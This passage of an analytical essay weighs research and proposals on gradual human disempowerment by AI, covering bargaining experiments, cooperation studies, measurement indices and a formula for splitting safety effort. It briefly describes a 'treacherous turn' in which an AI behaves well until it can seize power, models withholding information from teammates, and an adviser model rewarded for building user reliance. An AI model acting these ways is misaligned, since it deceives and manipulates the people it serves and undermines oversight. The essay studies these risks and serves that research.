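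The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales.

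Anthropic describes this as a pilot with self-selected volunteers, who were its own employees. Getting a poor price for a bicycle is also very different from losing political influence, and people represented by Haiku still sold things they wanted to. But the result is a problem for the third step of Greenblatt's proposal, in which representatives warn people that they are losing out. People may not realise that a stronger AI has outmatched theirs, and a weak representative may not detect it either.

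*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer sales. Larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's choice of model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's. If this holds in real markets, companies may gain more from better AI than their customers do, because companies do most of the selling.

Bargaining power depends on more than having a better model, and other factors, such as patience, may matter more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied simulated negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Stronger models did better than weaker ones from the same developer in both roles, partly because they held out longer. But changing the model shifted the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience shifted it by about 40. When the models came from different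 developers, their ranking did not determine which one got more.

Patience in a negotiation depends partly on money. A landlord with many flats can leave one empty for a month, but a tenant whose lease ends on Friday has to sign something. Giving them equally good AI would not make their bargaining positions equal. The AI might also fail to use an advantage its owner has. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models conceded more when they had good alternatives and plenty of time than when they were in a weak position. The study tested models such as GPT-4.1, and newer ones may do better.

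*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews some early evidence that people with weaker AI agents predictably lose out. It discusses two remedies, a basic level of service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, and suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily. Credentials would help two neighbours trade a bicycle, but they wouldn't help a tenant, who can't insist on a landlord with an equally weak agent. The paper also points out that personal agents could reduce an existing inequality, the enormous power online platforms have over their users.

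### Whether help would come in time

A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal argued that representatives would be useless until it was too late. While AI still needs a skilled user to get the best out of it, people with expertise, money and time have the advantage. A labourer who knows nothing about AI would be competing with corporate lawyers and government departments whose full-time job is to win. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, it can also do the labourer's job, so he has already lost his bargaining power.

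This assumes that both changes happen at about the same time, but an AI could give excellent advice about savings and elections years before robots could replace builders or nurses. Greenblatt himself was unsure whether good advisers would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened, though he thought people could speed up their development.

The commenter also asked what a representative could do for someone who was hopelessly outclassed by robots and had nothing to bargain with. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sketches a scheme that would help, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Each representative would then have investments to manage, and people would not depend on a new payment from the state every year, though they would still depend on the state to protect what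 they owned.

Somebody would have to train these representatives and pay for the computing power. The commenter doubted that powerful people would leave such a system alone. A government might make the reasonable demand that every representative put the law above its owner's wishes, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that powerful people are divided. American politicians need support from rival factions to pass a law, and if several factions had strong AI, some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it.

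Such rivalries have often protected the public. But factions have courted ordinary people partly because they needed votes, money or labour from them. A faction that could win without these would have less reason to defend other people's representatives, though it might still do so on principle or to frustrate a rival.

### Advice that leaders ignore

Davidson hopes that a few well-advised leaders could agree to stop a slide towards disempowerment, but they would have to take the advice. A participant in the discussion of his notes accepted that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones. Leaders can already get good advice, and many prefer advisers who agree with them. For example, governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have not cut emissions fast enough.

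One answer was that leaders would probably heed a warning that everyone was about to die, but might miss a warning that the future would be much worse than it could have been. Gradual disempowerment could well produce the second kind of warning for a long time. It is also unclear whether the most popular AI would give that warning. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, so companies that compete for users' approval may have little reason to sell an AI that gives unwelcome warnings.

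Davidson raised further obstacles when he argued against himself. Hundreds of people might need to agree, including senior staff at AI companies, the companies' owners and the officials who can block each other in a democracy. Some would refuse a deal that benefited both sides because they considered the other side evil. Davidson expects power to be more concentrated than this, which would make agreement easier. But the fewer people take part, the less the agreement protects everyone else.

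### Does cooperation get easier as everyone gets smarter?

Much of this depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more capable together. In these problems, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. One of Kulveit's co-authors, who raised the question, was not certain, but doubted that even perfectly aligned representatives would necessarily solve such problems in people's favour.

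The co-author's example is a group of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to commit themselves first. If one state can bind itself never to accept less than 70% of the gains from a deal, the other does best to take the remaining 30%, so both hurry to make that commitment. If both succeed, they need 140% of the gains and no deal is possible. States with weaker diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing agreement because they suspect it would disempower them later.

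*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), whose many authors include Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, explains why greater intelligence may not help negotiators reach a deal. When they don't know each other's limits, asking for more risks a refusal. Say a painting is worth $40 to its owner, and a buyer values it at anything from $40 to $100, with every amount equally likely. At a price of $50, the owner makes $10 five times out of six, an average of about $8. At $70, she makes $30 half the time, an average of $15, which is the most any single price can earn her. Even a more intelligent owner would therefore ask for $70, and half the time a sale that would have benefited both of them would fail.

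AI could change this if it let each side prove what it wanted or would do. States might allow an AI inspector to examine secret weapons plans and report only whether they broke a treaty. But Davidson argued that to trust a rival's AI, a country would want its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse because it couldn't be sure the inspecting AI would keep its secrets, so each AI would have to be verified before it could verify the other.

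Others are more hopeful. The research organisation Forethought thinks that near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to coordinate, settle disagreements and hold each other to account. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, presents a positive vision in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining is easy enough. AI agents would make bargaining easier, but a comment on the Cosmos Institute's page objects that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system or bribe the enforcers. It adds that AIs may differ in intelligence far more than humans do, which would take the world further from the one Coase imagined.

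Experiments so far are inconclusive. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested about the easiest possible case for cooperation. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information other copies held. A copy lost nothing by sharing it, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, the weaker o3-mini 50% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the researchers made sharing automatic, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks but had often withheld information.

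General ability hardly correlated with performance across the eight models tested, but eight is too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The copies also had the same goal, unlike rival diplomats. Changing the rules did help. A small bonus for sharing made the uncooperative models more cooperative, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task.

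In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small models compete for a resource that could serve only some of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, groups of varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than a simple baseline group did. When it could serve more, they overloaded it less often, so the title overstates the result. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI systems that can negotiate, because the agents could not talk to one another, and Johnson built the baseline agents to use the resource at exactly the rate it could bear, while the others had to discover that rate.

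*Worse Together* (2026) is closer to Greenblatt's proposal because it is about teams of AI agents that serve several users. It describes how the teams' performance breaks down. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, reviewing experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions to autonomous agents with limited options, including in games where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot.

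Together, the experiments suggest that the rules and incentives around AI agents affect cooperation at least as much as the agents' ability does, so it is unsafe to assume that smarter AI will bring cooperation by default. The findings also give some hope, because people can choose the rules if they still have enough influence.

### Whom later AI would serve

Kulveit doubts that people will be free to choose when the time comes. Mowshowitz describes two phases, in which people first solve alignment and then try to stay in control. Kulveit objected that the phases already overlap, because the forces that could disempower people are shaping how companies build AI. For example, developers who see themselves as racing for their country may assume that the AI will serve "us" without asking who that includes.

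The same thing could happen at each later stage. Early AI systems help companies lobby, help ministers draft laws and influence what voters read. The resulting institutions then decide who gets an AI representative, how capable it is and whose orders it puts first. An excellent AI in 2040 might faithfully serve a ministry that stopped serving the public in 2035. This danger would remain even if Davidson is right that partly aligned AI would soon become well aligned, because better alignment makes an AI serve its owner more faithfully without changing who the owner is.

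In a mocking illustration by Kulveit, a citizen asks a wise and helpful AI whether humanity is losing control. The AI politely confirms that it is, and says that only a massive reform of government would help. It can't advise on reform, because doing so would be illegal and systems loyal to the government are watching, so it offers some advice on mental health instead.

A defender of AI representatives replied that people who run organisations would be too shrewd to put an AI in charge that didn't answer to them. They would ask their own AI how a new arrangement would affect their power, and reject it if the answer was bad. Self-interest would be enough, so they wouldn't have to cooperate with anyone. This is a strong reply to the fear that every human will lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who don't run organisations, because the leaders' representatives would be protecting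 the leaders.

Early choices matter most for risks that are hard to reverse. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that patterns in how people use AI agents become far harder to change once they are entrenched. Someone who trusts later AI to work out the best tax system or voting rules can reasonably leave those details for later. Postponing the question of who will have capable AI representatives, and who will control them, is much riskier because the later AI that people are counting on may already be working for someone else.

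## What can be done now, and how much effort it merits

Leaving gradual disempowerment to later AI would be more reasonable if people could do nothing useful about it today. Even some of the people most worried about it partly accept that premise. A commenter asked what fractions of safety work should go to gradual disempowerment and to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper that named gradual disempowerment, replied that it is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

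Work on testing a model for deception can start as soon as someone funds it, but a researcher who wants to study a slow loss of influence first has to decide what to measure, and may have to collect the data too. Progress will therefore be slow at first, but that doesn't make the problem intractable, because early work in a small field can achieve a lot.

The commenter also made a harsher argument, about a hypothetical small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of about 2020 and had $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation. The commenter doubted that this group would have done better than people in 2020, who could see the problems and still couldn't fix them. This is a fair warning that a correct forecast doesn't bring influence. But the group could have acted on some things before they became hard to change. In 1996, for example, the US Congress passed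 the law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. A few well-prepared people might have affected the debate over that law much more easily than anyone could affect the large companies that grew up under it.

### What people have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they suggested partial measures. Researchers could track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. People could strengthen their influence through faster and more representative democratic processes. The least developed suggestion was research on how to align a whole civilisation, rather than a single AI system,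 with human interests.

Competition will keep pushing people to drop such restrictions. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and colleagues, thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". In May 2025 he published a list of research projects, many of which he thought a motivated undergraduate could advance in 10 to 20 hours.

Several of the projects are mainly historical research. Douglas wants historians to work out how power shifted in cases such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India, and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. He also asks why Norway didn't become a typical "rentier" state, one that lives on its natural resources and has little need of its citizens' taxes. Norway is useful to study because a government that lives on AI profits might resemble one that lives on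 oil. If researchers could explain why oil money didn't weaken Norway's democracy, other countries might be able to copy some of what it did. The lessons may be limited, though, because Norway still needed its people as workers and was already a democracy when it found the oil.

Other projects would test assumptions that both sides rely on. Many economic models take property rights for granted, and Douglas wants models in which those rights can weaken. He also wants research on how gradual disempowerment interacts with other risks, because a remedy for one can make another worse. He guesses that putting all advanced AI development in one national laboratory would reduce racing and misuse, but might make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state.

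Greenblatt prefers a legal change he calls mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let other firms fine-tune their models (train them further to change how they behave). Either outside inspectors would check that the access was good enough, or the companies would hand their models to secure third parties that provided it. Many firms could then compete to sell versions loyal to the user, and the original developers would still earn money. Browsers already work a little like this, since Google's Chrome and many of its rivals use the same code, Chromium. Separate safeguards would stop people from using the models to make bioweapons.

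One commenter objected that AI companies owe their power to their profits and to having better AI than the public, and that fine-tuning access would change neither. Another replied that cheap enough access could reduce the profits. Greenblatt addresses the gap in ability with a separate proposal that companies release new models more often. A legislature could start drafting his fine-tuning plan now, but the plan depends on outside firms being able to make a model more loyal to its user than the developer did. Researchers could begin to test this on existing models.

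Douglas and Greenblatt disagree about AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Douglas wants benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, because developers tend to improve whatever benchmarks measure. He thinks the period in which such teams beat AI alone will be valuable for getting things done, and he wants to extend it. Greenblatt doubts that this would help much, because companies already have huge incentives to make AI useful to their customers, and more useful AI attracts more investment in all AI, including AI that replaces people. Douglas accepts that this could make the problem worse in some ways. Even if the benchmarks didn't extend the period, they might still be worth having to measure how much people contribute.

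A practical obstacle to international limits is that countries would need a way to check each other's compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of a 1987 nuclear arms treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can yet show whether officers in a foreign army make decisions themselves or just approve what an AI suggests. Countries are unlikely to agree to keep humans in charge until someone invents one, and engineers and diplomats could begin this work well before any treaty.

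### What researchers have produced since 2025

Researchers have made some progress on measurement. To count risky conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues first defined three dangers. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

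The team then automated the search for these problems. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For example, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on a moral question would count as mild, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance would count as severe. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and signs of harm were generally more common where these circumstances were stronger.

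More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" would count as close whether the human had chosen "mild" or "severe". But the team published its instructions to the model, so other AI companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots and outsiders could suggest improvements.

The study covers individuals because privacy restrictions limited the team to single conversations. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but have GPS. By the same definition, a worker who understood her situation perfectly and acted on her own values would count as fully empowered even if no employer or government needed her any more.

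Oberman's model is useful mainly for comparing safeguards. A short calculation shows why the AI adviser in it encourages reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A message that encourages reliance costs the AI 0.1 points of approval immediately, because it is slightly less helpful than a plain answer. It then adds 0.01 points in every later round, because users who rely on the AI question it less. Each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 rounds to pay off, and earns

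0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.95<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 0.097

This is just below the cost of 0.1, but a sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102.

A safety check at launch would miss the danger, because the AI's influence starts small and grows with use. Oberman finds that two other safeguards help somewhat. Capping how much of a person's behaviour can follow the AI's advice also caps how much control they can lose in future, although the AI may still have an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough, for example by wiping the AI's memory, removes that incentive. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened, such as the sale of a house on the AI's advice. Both also make the AI less useful, and neither stops people's skills from fading.

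Companies could already offer AI advisers that don't remember everything. But nobody knows how to measure the share of a real person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice, so a company couldn't yet enforce a limit on that share. Oberman points out that the people running any institution that set such a limit would be AI users themselves. The guarantee applies to one person and one adviser, and may not hold for a whole society.

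Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring influence over society in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND. They model "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. They propose tracking how many members the smallest of these coalitions have, who those members are, and how decisive power is distributed.

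Suppose a pensions board has five human members and decides by majority, so any three can settle a matter. If AI systems take two of the seats, nine of the ten possible groups of three include at least one AI, but no group can win without a human. If AI systems take a third seat, they can outvote the humans on everything. This change would show up in a count of the groups that can win without a human, but a count of human jobs would show only a steady decline.

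Such a count can also miss a loss of influence. Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI may control which options reach the people who decide. A board's five human members could all keep their seats but choose only among plans an AI had selected. Kulveit's example of the British king suggests that informal power is also hard to count. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which a ministry could do next month without a better theory.

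*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. Its four parts cover who produces culture, who selects what people see, how much time people spend with other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI's output is compared with human work. The production part is 1 minus a weighted average of AI's share in each area of culture. If AI made 20% of films and 60% of short videos, and both areas had equal weight, the score would be 0.6. The weights are a matter of judgement and could change the score a lot. With three-quarters of the weight on short videos, it would be 0.5. A falling score also wouldn't show whether people had lost anything they cared about, since some may prefer the new videos.

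Smaller projects have appeared too. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes an index that compares countries and counts an indicator only where data exist. This avoids penalizing poor countries for missing statistics, but it might also make secretive governments look better than they should. *I started with a workplace question* reports a survey in which daily AI users were the most likely to describe deferring to AI and struggling to do tasks without it. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who already found the tasks hard may have been more likely to use AI daily.

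Most of this work measures or models the problem, and very little has tested a remedy. Lack of money is one reason, as Kulveit's underfunded study of bargaining between AIs shows, though we can't tell from one case how much other work is waiting for a grant. Some money is available, since Oberman's research had support from Coefficient Giving and a Canadian research council. People's time also seems to be scarce. Douglas said that indicators were the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was making no effort to do it. He offered comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan for any of the projects, and later noted that he had received seven.

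### A formula for dividing the effort

People can therefore do useful work on gradual disempowerment now, but less of it is ready to start than work on takeover. How much effort it should get is a separate question. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so each extra person tends to achieve less. Todd argues for preventing pandemics partly because that work gets about $1 billion a year from philanthropists, while climate change gets $6–10 billion.

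A simple way to represent this is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Let x<sub>1</sub> be the effort on sudden risks and x<sub>2</sub> the effort on diffuse ones. With a fixed total, the best split maximises

w<sub>1</sub> ln x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ln x<sub>2</sub>

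where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the weights of the two risks. One more unit of effort adds w<sub>1</sub>/x<sub>1</sub> to the total if it goes to sudden risks and w<sub>2</sub>/x<sub>2</sub> if it goes to diffuse ones. If these amounts differ, moving someone to the work with the higher figure improves the result. At the best split they are equal, and so

x<sub>1</sub>/x<sub>2</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>/w<sub>2</sub>

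Each weight is the product of four numbers: the probability of the catastrophe, the loss if it happens, the tractability of the problem, and the share of the work that can't wait. The table shows illustrative cases. Its last column applies each split to the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count of AI safety staff.

| Assumptions | Sudden to diffuse | Diffuse share | Staff on diffuse risks |
|---|---|---|---|
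| Probabilities of 10% and 1%, all else equal | 10 to 1 | 9% | 100 |
| The same, but diffuse work is half as tractable and half as urgent | 40 to 1 | 2.4% | 27 |
| Probabilities of 10% and 5%, all else equal | 2 to 1 | 33% | 367 |
| The same, but diffuse work is half as tractable and half as urgent | 8 to 1 | 11% | 122 |

At most, an estimated 33 people worked on gradual disempowerment. If everyone else in the count worked on sudden risks, the split would be about 32 to 1. That is close to right under the assumptions behind the 40 to 1 ratio, but far too lopsided under the assumptions behind any of the other ratios, including the 10 to 1 that matches Davidson's guess.

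A person choosing a career can use the same numbers. Suppose sudden risks are ten times as important as diffuse ones, and 1,067 people now work on sudden risks and 33 on diffuse ones. One more person would then achieve about three times as much on diffuse risks as on sudden ones, because so few people work on the diffuse ones. If sudden risks were 40 times as important, that person would achieve about 20% less on diffuse risks than on sudden ones.

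The formula is easy to misuse by counting one consideration twice. Suppose someone thinks that researchers will understand gradual disempowerment much better in ten years. They might halve its tractability, because work today is less productive, and also halve the share that can't wait, because later work will be better. If both changes reflect the same belief, the weight should fall by half instead of three-quarters, and the split should be 20 to 1 instead of 40 to 1.

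Logarithmic returns are also only an assumption. If the value of an extra person falls faster, with the inverse square of the number already working, weights of 10 to 1 justify a split of only about 3 to 1. If it falls more slowly, with the inverse square root, they justify 100 to 1. Nobody has measured how fast it falls in AI safety. A very small field might even have increasing returns at first, because researchers need colleagues to check their work and shared data to build on. Thirty people might then achieve far more than ten times as much as three isolated ones.

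The formula also treats the two efforts as separate, so it undervalues work that reduces both kinds of risk, such as keeping humans in army and civil service posts.

### What can wait

The share of work that can't wait is the least familiar of the four numbers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows the value of preserving it and development can't be undone. They showed that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to develop now, even if they don't mind taking risks, because preserving the area keeps both options open.

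Suppose a ministry can replace its pension caseworkers with AI, saving £10 million both this year and next. Next year it will find out whether it needed their knowledge. There is an even chance that it did, in which case their absence will cost it £34 million that year. If the ministry automates now and can't get the caseworkers back, it saves £20 million and loses £17 million on average, for an average gain of £3 million. That looks better than never automating.

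If the ministry waits, it saves nothing this year. Next year it automates only if it has learned that it doesn't need the caseworkers, so it has an even chance of saving £10 million, worth £5 million on average. Waiting is therefore better, but only because the ministry can't reverse its decision. If it could rehire the caseworkers at once, it should automate immediately. It would save £10 million this year, keep the AI next year only if it had done no harm, and gain £15 million on average.

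Expecting to learn more later is a reason to put off research that isn't urgent, because a funder who saves money this year can pay for a better study in future. It is also a reason to put off dismissing the last people who know how to run a service without AI, because that may be irreversible. Someone can therefore accept much of Davidson's argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and still want hospitals and ministries to keep trained staff in the meantime. But when an AI finds cancers that doctors miss, patients will die if a hospital delays using it. The case for delay is much weaker when the hospital can use the AI and keep its doctors in practice.

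Waiting also has no value unless people learn something while they wait. A researcher who wants to know in 2036 how far officials' skills have declined will need test results from 2026, and it will be too late to collect them. Baseline measurements are therefore among the most urgent work on diffuse risks, even for someone who wants to postpone nearly everything else. They cost little compared with most remedies.

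Other projects are easier to leave for later. The records of the Meiji Restoration will still exist in ten years, and AI may make them quicker to study, although the lessons would be more useful before governments make the relevant decisions. Douglas expects that people will probably have to wait for early, aligned human-level AI to solve the theory of how to align a civilisation, but he thinks it can't hurt to try in advance.

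Work on new ways of making collective decisions seems harder to postpone. An *Intelligence Curse* co-author, replying to Greenblatt, expected governments to be more willing to adopt a new method of coordination if other people had already used it at scale. In a crisis, a government may find an untried method too risky to adopt, however good the theory is. Greenblatt agreed that AI could help speed up important government processes, but thought progress on that would be tricky now.

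### A fair ratio of too little

The formula divides a fixed total effort between the two risks, so even a perfect ratio doesn't show that either gets enough. Finding the right total requires including the cost of the work. If each person costs k, measured in the same units as the benefit, the best number of people is w<sub>1</sub>/k for sudden risks and w<sub>2</sub>/k for diffuse ones, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

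Suppose those numbers are 10,000 and 250. A field with 1,000 people on sudden risks and 25 on diffuse ones has the right ratio, 40 to 1, but only a tenth of the people it needs on each. Moving staff from sudden risks to diffuse ones would make things worse, while hiring more people for either would make things better. Diffuse risks in this field would be neglected in absolute terms, but not unjustifiably neglected relative to sudden ones. Duvenaud seems to think the real field is similarly short of effort. When he called gradual disempowerment less shovel-ready, he described work on the treacherous turn as still underfunded in absolute terms.

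A rough calculation suggests that the right number of researchers for diffuse risks could be well above 33, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. One year of the world's economic output, about $110 trillion, is a very low value for the loss from a permanent catastrophe. Even at that value, a 1% probability gives an expected loss of $1.1 trillion, and cutting the probability by a hundredth, to 0.99%, would be worth $11 billion. At $300,000 each, 33 researchers would cost about $10 million a year. A year of their work would pay for itself if it had a one in a thousand chance of achieving that cut.

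This kind of calculation can make almost any research on a large enough disaster look worthwhile, so it shouldn't carry much weight by itself. The one-in-a-thousand chance is a guess, and someone who guessed one in a million would reach the opposite conclusion. The calculation mostly shows how intractable the work would have to be for 33 people to be too many. The results since 2025 are modest, but they make it hard to believe the work is that intractable.

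More work on diffuse risks doesn't always mean less work on sudden ones. Duvenaud suggested that how to divide the effort might matter less than it seems, partly because the two kinds of work may need different skills. The trade-off is real for grants and for machine learning researchers who could do either kind of work, but it is much weaker for economists, lawyers and historians. A historian whom a university pays to study how Japan's samurai lost their position probably wouldn't otherwise be testing AI models for deception.
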